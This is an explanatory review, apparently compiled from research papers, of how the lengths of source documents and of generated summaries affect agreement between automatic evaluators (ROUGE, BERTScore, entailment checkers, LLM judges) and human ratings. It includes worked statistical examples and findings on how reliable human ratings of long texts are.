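# How source length and output length affect the agreement between automatic evaluators and human ratings of long texts

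## Automatic evaluators, human ratings and the two lengths

An automatic evaluator is a program that gives a text a score or a verdict in place of a human rater. Developers use evaluators to compare systems that write summaries, reports and translations, because human rating is slow and expensive. The scores are useful only if they agree with human ratings, and for long texts this agreement can depend on the lengths of the source and the output being judged.

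A meta-evaluation tests evaluators against human ratings. *Less is More for Long Document Summary Evaluation by LLMs* (Wu, Iso and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way on 204 summaries that language models had written. The summaries covered reports from GovReport, a collection of reports that two US research agencies wrote for members of Congress. The reports averaged 8,553 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the summaries 500. Human raters scored each summary separately for being true to the report and for including its main points. The study compared their ratings with the scores GPT-4 gave after reading the whole report, only its opening pages, or a few dozen sentences that another program had selected.

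Here the report is the source, meaning the document or documents behind the text being judged, and the summary is the candidate, the text being judged. The length of either can cause problems on its own. A long source gives the evaluator more chances to overlook the passage that matters. A long candidate contains more statements to check and leaves more room for length bias, a tendency to score longer (or shorter) candidates higher than human raters would.

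In practice, longer sources tend to have longer outputs. Of the four collections that Wu and colleagues used, GovReport and a set of biomedical papers have the longest sources and the longest summaries, at 500 and 403 tokens, compared with 178 and 236 for the other two. So if an evaluator agrees less with human ratings on government reports than on short stories, that comparison alone cannot show whether the cause is source length, summary length or subject matter.

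Researchers usually measure both lengths in tokens, the units in which language models process text. A tokeniser typically keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into frequent strings of characters, so token counts differ from word counts and vary slightly between models. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, and it must hold the instructions, the source, the candidate and the answer. The GPT-4 version that Wu and colleagues used had a window of about 8,000 tokens, and they cut the source whenever the prompt exceeded it, so even their "full document" condition left out part of the longer reports. Windows have grown since, but Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, still lost some judgments to overflow when long candidates shared the prompt with reference material and scoring instructions.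 Their candidates averaged about 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 in the seven earlier test collections that they list, so most of what researchers know about model-based judging comes from texts of a page or less.

The context budget is the number of source and candidate tokens that an evaluator may read for one judgment. It can be much smaller than the context window, usually to limit cost.

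### Kinds of evaluator

The oldest evaluators in common use compare the candidate with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of scores that count the n-grams (runs of n words) and other units that a machine summary shares with human-written ones. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate, precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that appear in the reference, and the F1 score combines the two. If the reference is "the agency missed its deadline" and the candidate is "the agency met its deadline", four of the five words match, so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, is 0.8 even though the sentences have opposite meanings.

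*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives credit for words with similar meanings as well as identical words. It turns every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its sentence, and pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text. Recall is the average similarity over the reference's tokens, and precision is the average over the candidate's. This lets "consumers prefer imported cars" match "people like foreign cars", though they share only the word "cars".

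*References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of recent summarisation papers and BERTScore in 44%. The same study scored human summaries of news articles against other human summaries of the same article. The best and worst ROUGE-1 results for an article were about 35 points apart on a 100-point scale, so the score depends a good deal on whose summary is the reference. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore uses the source, so a longer source can affect them only indirectly, through what the reference's author chose to include. Candidate length has a direct effect, because extra sentences can raise n-gram recall but never lower it, and they usually lower precision.

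Entailment checkers compare the candidate with the source rather than with a reference. They build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Models for this task were trained mostly on single sentences, and Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They therefore split the source into sentences, a form of chunking, and ran the model on each source sentence paired with each summary sentence. In their example, the summary has three sentences, whose highest entailment scores against any source sentence are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The mean, 0.67, is the summary's score, and the 0.04 identifies the faulty sentence. Aggregation is the rule for combining partial scores into one, here a maximum followed by a mean. When the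 same kind of model was given the whole document and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91 and did not detect the error. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes a later checker that works on longer passages and was trained on synthetic cases in which several sentences must be combined to support a claim.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare candidates. It can grade one candidate (pointwise judging), choose between two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise). For the government reports, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of the quality to be scored, a five-point scale with a description of each point, the source or an extract from it, and the summary. A prompt can also include a reference or leave out the source, so LLM judges are the most flexible of these evaluators and the hardest to describe in general terms.

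Reward models learn from records of which answers people preferred. *JudgeBench* (2024) distinguishes them from pairwise LLM judges because a reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. Developers use reward models mainly to train other language models, so if a reward model scores longer answers higher, the models trained with it can learn to write longer texts.

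### Measures of agreement

Suppose a rater and an evaluator have both scored five summaries. The numbers are invented.

| Summary | Human rating | Evaluator score | Human rank | Evaluator rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 40 | 5 | 4 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation, and here it is 0.87. Spearman's correlation, ρ, does the same for the ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries. The differences here are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so their squares sum to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the evaluator had given B 100 instead of 90, r would drop to 0.83, but ρ would not change because the ranks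 would be the same.

Kendall's τ compares how the evaluator and the rater order each pair of summaries. Five summaries make ten pairs. The evaluator orders eight as the rater does and reverses two (A with B, and D with E), so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, here 0.8. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, and an evaluator that guesses at random should land near 0.5 on accuracy and 0 on τ. A τ of 0.6 in one paper and an accuracy of 0.8 in another may therefore describe identical behaviour. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, and Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct only if both the evaluator and the rater have one.

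Plain accuracy can mislead for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether the source supports a claim. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, a checker that approves everything would be right 90.6% of the time, because that share of the summaries is consistent with the source under the labelling of Laban and colleagues. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, so the same checker would score 50%. On ten collections of human-labelled claims, the best *MiniCheck* model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% and GPT-4 reached 75.3%.

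All of these figures depend on which people supplied the human ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one LLM judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. Averaged over four qualities, the judge's correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings predicted the rest of the group's fairly well (about 0.62), so the crowdworkers were not answering at random, but the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did. The study does not settle which group was right. The groups also followed different procedures, as the experts saw one another's first scores before a second round. Separately, random error within a group also lowers correlations.

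### Single summaries and whole systems

Instance-level agreement is how closely an evaluator scores individual summaries as a person would. System-level agreement is how closely it ranks the summarisers as people do, based on average scores over many outputs from each. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) gives the usual formulas. The system-level formula averages each system's scores over all documents, then correlates the evaluator's averages with the human ones. The instance-level formula correlates evaluator and human scores across the different systems' summaries of each document, then takes the mean over documents. Some studies instead pool all candidates into one correlation.

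Agreement can differ completely between the two levels. In this invented example, three systems each summarise four reports, and every cell shows the human rating followed by the evaluator's score, both out of ten.

| System | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 / 7 | 7 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 |
| Y | 8 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 4 / 8 | 6 / 6 |
| Z | 9 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 5 | 9 / 5 | 7 / 7 |

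Pearson's r is only 0.14 across the twelve summaries, and the four within-report correlations average −0.06. Across the three system averages, r is 1. The evaluator is often off by four points on a single summary, but it scores each system too high as often as too low, so the errors cancel out in the averages.

Real judges' errors do not always average out. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges decide 4,000 contests between chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Median agreement on single contests was 0.22 by Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the judges, with κ of 0.27 and 0.30, still ranked the nine chatbots almost as the users had (τ of 0.89), but a third had a κ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports similarly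 mixed results for ratings of how language models behave. Correlations between judges and people ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 on single samples and improved substantially after averaging by model, though they stayed poor for one trait, deference.

Averaging can also fail to bring metrics into agreement with human ratings. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) reports that system rankings from commonly reported metrics had either no correlation or a negative correlation with human rankings. Even a high system-level correlation may come largely from easy comparisons between very good and very bad systems. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) kept only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores, as in most research, and their best estimate of ROUGE's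 correlation with human judgment fell to nearly 0. Length bias is a particular worry at the system level. If an evaluator favours long texts and one system writes long texts, the evaluator errs in that system's favour every time, so averaging does not remove the error.

### Faithfulness and coverage

The rater in the opening case gave two grades because a summary can fail on faithfulness or on coverage. Faithfulness, which some studies call consistency, is whether the source supports everything in the summary. Laban and colleagues note that a summary is accurate but inconsistent if it adds correct background from outside the source. Coverage, which studies often measure as relevance, is whether the summary includes the important content of the source.

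To check faithfulness, an evaluator compares each claim in the candidate with the source. Most claims can be checked against only the passage that bears on them. *MiniCheck* explicitly assumes that a single document is enough to support each supported claim, though that document may still need careful reading. In one of the paper's examples, a summary states that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The source is an interview in which the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. The disagreement about weather is therefore made up, and the evaluator needs both speakers' remarks to detect this. Errors can also arise in extraction, the step that picks source sentences for the evaluator. If it misses the supporting sentence, a faithful claim will look made up. A few claims, such as "the report makes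 no recommendations", require the whole text.

An evaluator can judge a summary's coverage only against the parts of the source it has read. In *Efficient Attentions for Long Document Summarization*, which introduced GovReport, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the distinct word pairs that each report shares with its human-written summary. More than 18% of these pairs first appear in the second half of the report, compared with about 10% for scientific papers and patents. An evaluator that reads only the first half of the source will therefore miss more of what the summary should cover for a government report than for a patent, and it cannot tell how much it has missed.

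Question-based evaluators also differ in whether they test faithfulness or coverage. Laban and colleagues describe FEQA, which tests faithfulness by drawing questions from the summary and checking whether the source gives the same answers. An earlier method tests coverage by drawing its questions from the source, and QuestEval does both.

The older evaluators tend to track either relevance or consistency, but not both. On the GovReport summaries, Wu and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 correlated 0.53 with human ratings of relevance and −0.12 with ratings of consistency. For SummaC, the figures were 0.05 and 0.39. Reference-based scores do not all track relevance better than consistency. BARTScore, which Wu and colleagues place in that group, correlated 0.18 with relevance and 0.51 with consistency. ROUGE can track relevance without using the source because the person who wrote the reference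 had presumably read the whole report and decided what was important in it.

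## What probability theory predicts as texts get longer

Agreement with human raters can change with length even if the evaluator checks sentences equally well in long and short texts. A long text's score combines many small judgments, and the rule that combines them determines how errors in those judgments affect the score.

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) generalizes SummaC's pair-by-pair scoring by allowing a choice of minimum, mean or maximum over source parts, and again over candidate sentences. Across the eight collections the paper assembles, average summary length ranges from 3 to 19 sentences.

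The simplest calculations assume that each check has a fixed error rate, whatever the length of the text, and that errors are independent, so a mistake on one sentence doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next.

### Minimum over candidate sentences

If a summary counts as faithful only when every sentence is supported, its score is the minimum of its sentence scores, so one failed sentence fails the summary. Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences. It then wrongly flags a fully faithful summary of M sentences with probability 1 − 0.95^M, which is 34% at 8 sentences and 87% at 40.

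An error rate of 5% is not pessimistic. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) compared five LLM judges with manual labels of single sentences. The most accurate judge disagreed with the labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst on up to 29%. These figures include both missed errors and false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), at best 50.6% of the claims an automatic verifier flagged were real hallucinations. A 5% false alarm rate would give about the same share if 5% of all claims were unsupported and the verifier caught every one.

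False alarms can also make a verdict right for the wrong reason. If a 40-sentence summary contains one real error and the evaluator misses it, there is an 86% chance of a false alarm on at least one of the other 39 sentences. When that happens, the summary correctly fails, but the evaluator has flagged the wrong sentence.

To see what this does to agreement, let each sentence be faithful with probability p, independently of the others, and let the judge give the wrong verdict on a sentence with probability ε. The judge then passes a sentence with probability r = p + ε(1 − 2p). If human raters apply the strict rule without mistakes (whether they do is a separate question), Zhang and colleagues show that their labels correlate with the minimum and the mean of the judge's verdicts as follows:

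ρ(min) = [(p(1 − ε))^M − p^M r^M] / √[p^M(1 − p^M) · r^M(1 − r^M)]

ρ(mean) = p^M(1 − p)(1 − 2ε) / √[p^M(1 − p^M) · r(1 − r)/M]

With p = 0.95 and ε = 0.05, the formulas give these values:

| Sentences | Fully faithful summaries | Summaries the judge passes (minimum) | ρ(min) | ρ(mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 90.5% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 66.3% | 45.0% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 12.9% | 1.8% | 0.31 | 0.37 |

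The correlation for the minimum falls by more than half even though the judge's skill stays the same. The mean does slightly better on long summaries, even with raters who apply the strict rule, because one false alarm among 40 sentences lowers the mean by only 1/40. A better fit between the mean and human labels therefore does not prove that the raters were averaging. For each collection, Zhang and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the comparison between the mean and the minimum to be informative.

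The weakest assumption is that false alarms are independent across sentences. Some summaries are hard to check throughout, perhaps because they paraphrase heavily, and false alarms will cluster in them. Suppose half of all summaries have a 10% false alarm rate per sentence and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but the evaluator wrongly flags 28% of faithful summaries at 8 sentences and 49% at 40, instead of the 34% and 87% expected under independence. Clustering slows the rise in wrongly flagged summaries as length increases, and can cap it.

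### Maximum over source chunks

A supported sentence usually has its evidence in one or two places, so an evaluator that splits the source into chunks normally keeps the best match among them. Each extra chunk then gives an unsupported sentence another chance to seem supported. If that chance is 2% per chunk, the sentence passes with probability 1 − 0.98^n over n chunks, which is 18% for 10 chunks and 64% for 50. SummaC treats each source sentence as a chunk, so a source of only 50 sentences gives it 50 chunks.

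Longer sources also make it slightly easier for supported sentences to pass. If the evaluator recognises the right passage 90% of the time and that passage is the only chunk, it accepts 90% of supported sentences and 2% of unsupported ones, a balanced accuracy of 94%. Adding 49 irrelevant chunks raises those rates to 96% and 64%, and balanced accuracy drops to 66%.

The 2% rate may be too low for irrelevant chunks. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven language models on whether a court decision supports a given claim. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly found support for 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of the claims that it did not mention. The models read whole decisions, so these are not rates per chunk, but they suggest that the rate depends heavily on whether the text contradicts the claim or does not mention it. An irrelevant chunk, by definition, does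 not mention the claim. At 9.55% per chunk, an unsupported claim would have a 63% chance of passing after ten irrelevant chunks.

Errors are not independent here either, because chunks often share content. Wan and colleagues note that taking the maximum implicitly assumes the documents do not overlap, but in one of their collections, the ten articles behind each summary all cover the same news event. If one article misleads the evaluator, a similar one probably will too, so the evaluator has fewer than ten independent chances of error.

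*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes an evaluator that deliberately uses overlapping chunks. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, for up to 31 chunks in all, and scores each claim as its strongest support minus its strongest contradiction. Once a source has 31 chunks, adding text makes the chunks longer but not more numerous. This limits the number of chances for false support, but the evaluator must then judge longer chunks as accurately as shorter ones, as the derivation assumes. The method also gives the whole text the worst possible score if contradiction outweighs support for any single claim, so it behaves much like taking the minimum over the candidate text's claims.

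Many evaluators combine a maximum over the source with a minimum over the candidate summary. A longer source makes these evaluators more lenient, and a longer candidate makes them stricter. When both grow together, the share of summaries that pass may barely change while agreement with human ratings gets worse.

### Mean over candidate sentences

Averaging sentence scores works better for long texts because the evaluator's random errors partly cancel. If those errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average error over M sentences is 1/√M of the standard deviation for one sentence. But the real differences between candidates can shrink in the same way. If every system makes errors at random in 5% of its sentences, long summaries will all have close to 95% supported sentences, leaving little difference for the evaluator to detect.

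Four variances determine the outcome. B is the variance in underlying quality between candidates, and W is the variance in quality between sentences of the same candidate. E is the variance of the evaluator's error on single sentences, and U is the variance of any error that affects a whole text equally, such as a dislike of its style. If the human rating is the true average quality of the sentences and the four components are independent, the correlation is

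r = √[(B + W/M) / (B + W/M + U + E/M)].

It rises with length when B × E is greater than W × U, falls when it is smaller and stays constant when the two are equal. These invented cases all start from the same correlation:

| Case | B | W | U | E | r, 1 sentence | r, 10 sentences | r, 40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates differ in underlying quality | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
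| Candidates differ only by chance | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Similar candidates, text-wide evaluator error | 0.1 | 4.9 | 1 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.41 |

Translation data show agreement rising with length. In *Training and Meta-Evaluating Machine Translation Evaluation Metrics at the Paragraph Level*, Deutsch, Juraska and colleagues (2023) joined adjacent rated sentences into paragraphs of one to ten sentences. Agreement on individual paragraphs improved with length for every metric except one. They suggest this happens because noise in the human and metric scores averages out if the metric is unbiased. The exception was Google's PaLM-2 model, prompted to give a score from 0 to 100. It gave many translations identical scores, while ties between human scores became rarer as paragraphs grew.

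The human score for a paragraph was the sum or average of its sentence ratings, so the study comes close to assuming the mean model. It is good evidence that evaluator noise cancels out, but weaker evidence about people who read ten sentences and give one overall rating.

### Unreliable ratings and narrow ranges

Unlike the human ratings considered so far, real ones contain errors, which lower the correlation even for a perfect evaluator. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains that if errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they leave the covariance of the two sets of scores unchanged but increase the spread of each set. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two spreads, so it falls. Rating more texts makes the estimate more stable but does not remove this reduction.

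Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences instead of random error. With R for reliability, the attenuation formula is

r(observed) = r(true) × √(R(human) × R(evaluator)).

If human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the maximum expected correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71, even for a perfectly reliable and correct evaluator. A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single human ratings of language models' interpretive responses had a reliability between 0.492 and 0.545, which puts the maximum between 0.70 and 0.74.

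Averaging the scores of several raters raises the ceiling. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of k comparable raters has reliability kR/(1 + (k − 1)R), so averaging three raters with R = 0.5 gives a reliability of 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.87. Length affects the ceiling through R(human). If reliability were 0.7 for short texts and 0.4 for long ones, the ceiling would drop from 0.84 to 0.63 with no change in the evaluator. Agreement can exceed the ceiling when the errors of the raters and the evaluator are related, for example when both are too generous to long texts.

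Correlation also depends on how much the candidates differ, an effect called range restriction. Suppose the correlation is r across all candidates, and the human ratings of a narrower set have k times the original standard deviation. If the relation is linear and the scatter around the line stays the same, the new correlation is rk/√(1 − r² + r²k²). A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 when the standard deviation halves and to 0.32 when it falls to a quarter.

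*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that the correlation between leading metrics and human ratings at the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation was as high as 0.9 across a large set of translation systems, but sometimes negative among the four best. With only four systems, chance alone can produce large swings in the correlation. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) argues that researchers should keep collecting human ratings of the newest summarisers, whose quality is presumably converging, and test whether metrics can distinguish between them.

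This affects any comparison between collections of different length. In Wan and colleagues' benchmark, the rated GovReport summaries come from the older models PEGASUS and BART. The DiverseSumm summaries come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two other chat models, and their sources are about three times as long. A difference in agreement between GovReport and DiverseSumm could come from a difference in the spread of summary quality as easily as from source length.

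Greater length can also narrow the range of ratings by itself. In the first table above, 95% of one-sentence summaries are fully faithful, compared with 13% of 40-sentence summaries. At 100 sentences the share would be 0.6%, so a yes-or-no label would hardly vary. On a five-point scale, long summaries whose true quality differs by a few percentage points may all receive the same rating.

### Pooling texts of different lengths

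Researchers can correlate scores within each source, pool all candidates, or average the correlations among translations by the same system, an option listed in *Ties Matter* (2023). Only the first method avoids comparing texts with different sources, and such comparisons let length affect the result.

Suppose the earlier judge with a 5% error rate checks equal numbers of 8-sentence and 40-sentence summaries. Under the minimum rule, its correlation is 0.60 on the short summaries, 0.31 on the long ones, and 0.65 on the mixture. The correlation is highest on the mixture because long summaries are more likely both to contain an error and to fail the check. A program that passed every short summary and failed every long one, without reading any of them, would have a correlation of 0.55 on the mixture, even though it would give every summary within a group the same result.

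Real metrics can benefit in this way. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports results for a test metric that uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a passage the same score. On English–German data, its pooled correlation with human ratings was 0.262, higher than that of BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU, an older word-overlap metric (0.149). When translations were grouped by source, its correlation was zero.

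Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that metrics may base their scores partly on length. In their Chinese–English data, longer translations contained more errors on average. XCOMET-Ensemble, a leading trained metric, almost never scored a translation of more than 400 characters above 0.9, although annotators had rated many of those translations perfect or nearly perfect. Penalizing length can therefore raise the pooled correlation while giving good long translations scores that are too low.

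Pooling texts of different lengths can also hide agreement. Suppose raters give two short summaries 6 and 8 and two long ones 4 and 6, while an evaluator biased towards longer texts gives the short ones 4 and 6 and the long ones 6 and 8. The evaluator ranks the summaries in the same order as the raters within each length, but the correlation across all four is zero.

Dilanni and Deutsch propose computing one correlation over all the score differences between translations of the same source. When they added a random amount to all the scores for each source, only the ordinary pooled correlation got worse. Comparing only candidates for the same source removes the effect of source length, but candidate length can still vary, since two summaries of one report may run to 200 and 600 words. Controlling for candidate length requires candidates of similar length or a statistical adjustment.

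### Predictions that data can test

- With a minimum over sentences, the share of faithful candidates that the evaluator flags should climb with candidate length. If it levels off well below 100%, the false alarms are clustered in certain texts.
- With a maximum over chunks, more unsupported sentences should pass when researchers add irrelevant source text, or cut the same source into more pieces. No increase would mean that false support is very rare or that the same sentences mislead the evaluator in every chunk.
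- With a mean over sentences, agreement should rise with length when candidates differ in underlying quality. A fall suggests an error that affects whole texts, or candidates that have become too similar.
- If unreliable ratings cause the drop on long texts, averaging more raters should narrow the gap between short and long. If the evaluator causes it, the gap should remain.
- If range restriction is responsible, agreement on long texts should recover once the set includes clearly better and clearly worse candidates of the same length.
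- If pooling is responsible, a score based on length alone should achieve much of the evaluator's correlation, and the evaluator's advantage should shrink among texts with similar source and candidate lengths.

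## How reliable human ratings of long texts are

The ceiling on agreement described above depends on how reliable the human ratings are, and few ratings exist for long texts. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers from 2018 to 2022 that used collections of summaries averaging at least 150 words. Of these, 101 had no human evaluation and 17 had people rate only short summaries. The other 44 had people rate long summaries, but usually fewer than 50 of them. Of these 44 papers, 33 had several raters per summary, but only 12 reported how far the raters agreed and only two released the raw ratings. Human ratings are scarce in large part because long summaries and sources make rating slow, difficult or expensive, a complaint made in 20 papers.

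Tests of automatic evaluators on long texts rely on a few released sets of human ratings, and two of the main ones date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers still use these two sets, although the summarisers whose output was rated are long out of date.

### Whole summaries and single clauses

In 37 of the 44 papers, raters gave one judgment to the whole summary. Krishna and colleagues compared this with a finer method, in which raters judge whether the source supports each short unit of the summary, often a clause. The score is the share of units that are supported. The researchers collected both kinds of rating for the same 120 summaries, with three raters for each. Some summarise science fiction stories from the SQuALITY collection, where sources average about 5,200 words and summaries 227. The rest summarise biomedical papers from PubMed, where sources average about 3,100 words and summaries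 205.

The table gives the average standard deviation of raters' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. In the third row, the summarisers could not copy runs of six words from the source.

| Summaries | Whole-summary ratings | Clause-by-clause ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| PubMed, copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

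Part of this improvement comes from averaging twenty verdicts, which cancels some of a rater's random errors in a way that a single overall impression can't. The two methods also used different raters, and the raters who judged clauses had first passed a test of spotting planted errors.

A smaller spread between raters doesn't help if the summaries' scores have also moved closer together. Correlation can check for this because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Krishna and colleagues resampled the raters and recalculated how several metrics correlated with their ratings. On PubMed, the uncertainty in these correlations averaged 0.15 with clause ratings and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings, so the gain in precision looks real. Both methods ranked the summarisers in the same order.

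Careful raters judged single clauses correctly 93% of the time in a test where half of the clauses contained a planted error. If a rater wrongly rejected 7% of supported clauses, a fully faithful summary of 20 clauses would have a 77% chance of having at least one clause rejected. Taking the majority verdict of three independent raters would reduce that chance to about 25%. The strict rule, under which one failed unit fails the summary, is therefore as vulnerable to errors in human verdicts as in automatic ones.

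Long sources slow raters down, and pointing them to the relevant passages doesn't help much overall. Krishna and colleagues had a program highlight the source sentences most likely to support each clause of a summary. Accuracy was 92% with highlights and 93% without, and the median time per clause was 48 seconds with them and 41 without. Highlights saved time only on the first few clauses of a summary (85 seconds instead of 116), before the raters knew the source well. Nearly all the raters considered it necessary to read the whole document. One reason is that a highlighted passage can show that a claim has support, but to reject a claim the rater has to search the rest of the source. Raters became much faster after about the first fifth of a summary's clauses, so rating ten more clauses from the same summary takes less time than rating ten from a new one.

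Rating smaller units does not improve agreement on every quality. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 300 answers to patients' questions, both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with three physicians per answer. Agreement on medical correctness, measured by Randolph's κ, rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences. Agreement on relevance (whether the answer addresses the question) fell from 0.71 to about 0.3. Whether a sentence is relevant often depends on the sentences around it. The physicians also judged whether answers mentioned the risks involved, which, like judging coverage, requires noticing what is missing. Agreement was low for whole answers, at 0.24, and was 0.27 or 0.43 for sentences, depending on how the study combined the ratings.

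The gain on correctness may be smaller than it looks, because Randolph's κ assumes that raters guessing at random would use all categories equally often. On a yes-or-no scale, two raters who each approved a random 95% of sentences would agree on 90.5% of them and score 0.81. Single sentences are more often free of error than whole answers, which raises κ even if raters judge them no more reliably. The answers were short, averaging between 106 and 170 tokens, so the study tests the method outside summarisation but not on longer texts.

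### Rating only part of a summary

Clause-by-clause rating gets more expensive as summaries grow, so Krishna and colleagues tested having each rater judge only a random half of the clauses. These scores correlated with the scores from all clauses (Kendall's τ of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%.

Some of that correlation is automatic, because the half is part of the whole. If one half of a summary's clauses gave no information about the other half, τ would still be between about 0.5 and 0.67 for normally distributed scores, depending on how closely the raters agreed. The observed values are clearly higher, but 0.5 is a fairer baseline than 0.

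Sampling too few clauses also makes ratings less consistent. On PubMed, when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, their scores varied more than whole-summary ratings did. A sample can also miss a rare error. If one clause in a summary is unsupported, three raters who read the same random half will miss it half the time, while three who each read their own random half, as in this study, will all miss it one time in eight. Krishna and colleagues accept that partial rating may work badly for summaries with very few errors, but add that the systems of the time made plenty. This is less reassuring now that summarisers have improved.

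Bologna and colleagues found much the same with medical answers, where ratings of three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings of all six that the physicians had judged. Physicians took an average of 460 seconds per answer to rate six sentences and 239 to rate the whole answer, so rating three sentences would take about as long as one overall rating. Statistical methods that combine a small number of human ratings with many automatic scores can further reduce the human effort.

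### Ratings of scientific papers and government reports

The other main set of ratings comes from Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* They trained 12 versions of the models BART and PEGASUS on scientific papers from arXiv and 12 on GovReport. Three raters then judged 204 summaries from each collection. Wu and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on the GovReport half. Each set of 204 includes all 12 summaries of every document chosen, so it covers only 17 source documents, which is very few for studying anything that varies between sources, such as their length.

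For faithfulness, the raters checked each of the 4,190 sentences for seven types of error, and a summary's score was the share of its sentences that were consistent. On average, 84% of raters agreed with the majority on a sentence, and Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.52. In an earlier study of short articles with similar error types, the figures were 91% and 0.58. This is the closest comparison of rater reliability at different lengths in these studies. The drop is small, and the texts, summarisers and raters all differed, so these figures don't show that length caused it.

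At least one error appeared in 35% of the models' arXiv summaries and 81% of their GovReport summaries, but much of that gap comes from summary length. The rated arXiv summaries average about 6 sentences and the GovReport ones about 15. If errors occur independently across sentences, the arXiv figure implies an error in roughly 7% of sentences. At that rate, 64% of 15-sentence summaries would contain at least one. The rest of the gap comes from GovReport's higher error rate per sentence, about 11%.

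For relevance, raters scored how many of the main ideas in the human-written reference summary appeared in the machine's summary. Of the 14 metrics tested, ROUGE-1 correlated best with these scores, at 0.53 on GovReport but only 0.29 on arXiv. ROUGE compares the summary with the same reference, so both the metric and the raters were measuring resemblance to one person's choice of content. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence that ROUGE would match people who had read the source and decided for themselves what mattered. Koh and colleagues also warn that ROUGE may do worse on summaries that paraphrase more.

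The best metrics for faithfulness were SummaC and a version of BARTScore, which scores a summary by the probability a summarisation model assigns it given the source. Koh and colleagues recalculated the correlations leaving out one type of error at a time to see which types the metrics detected. BARTScore was poor at catching wrong names and other errors about who or what a sentence describes, perhaps because the model still assigns a high probability to a related name from the same source. SummaC caught those errors well but did poorly on faulty links between sentences, such as a false cause, because it checks one sentence at a time. Averaging the two metrics raised the best correlation from 0.32 to 0.38 on arXiv and from 0.51 to 0.59 on GovReport.

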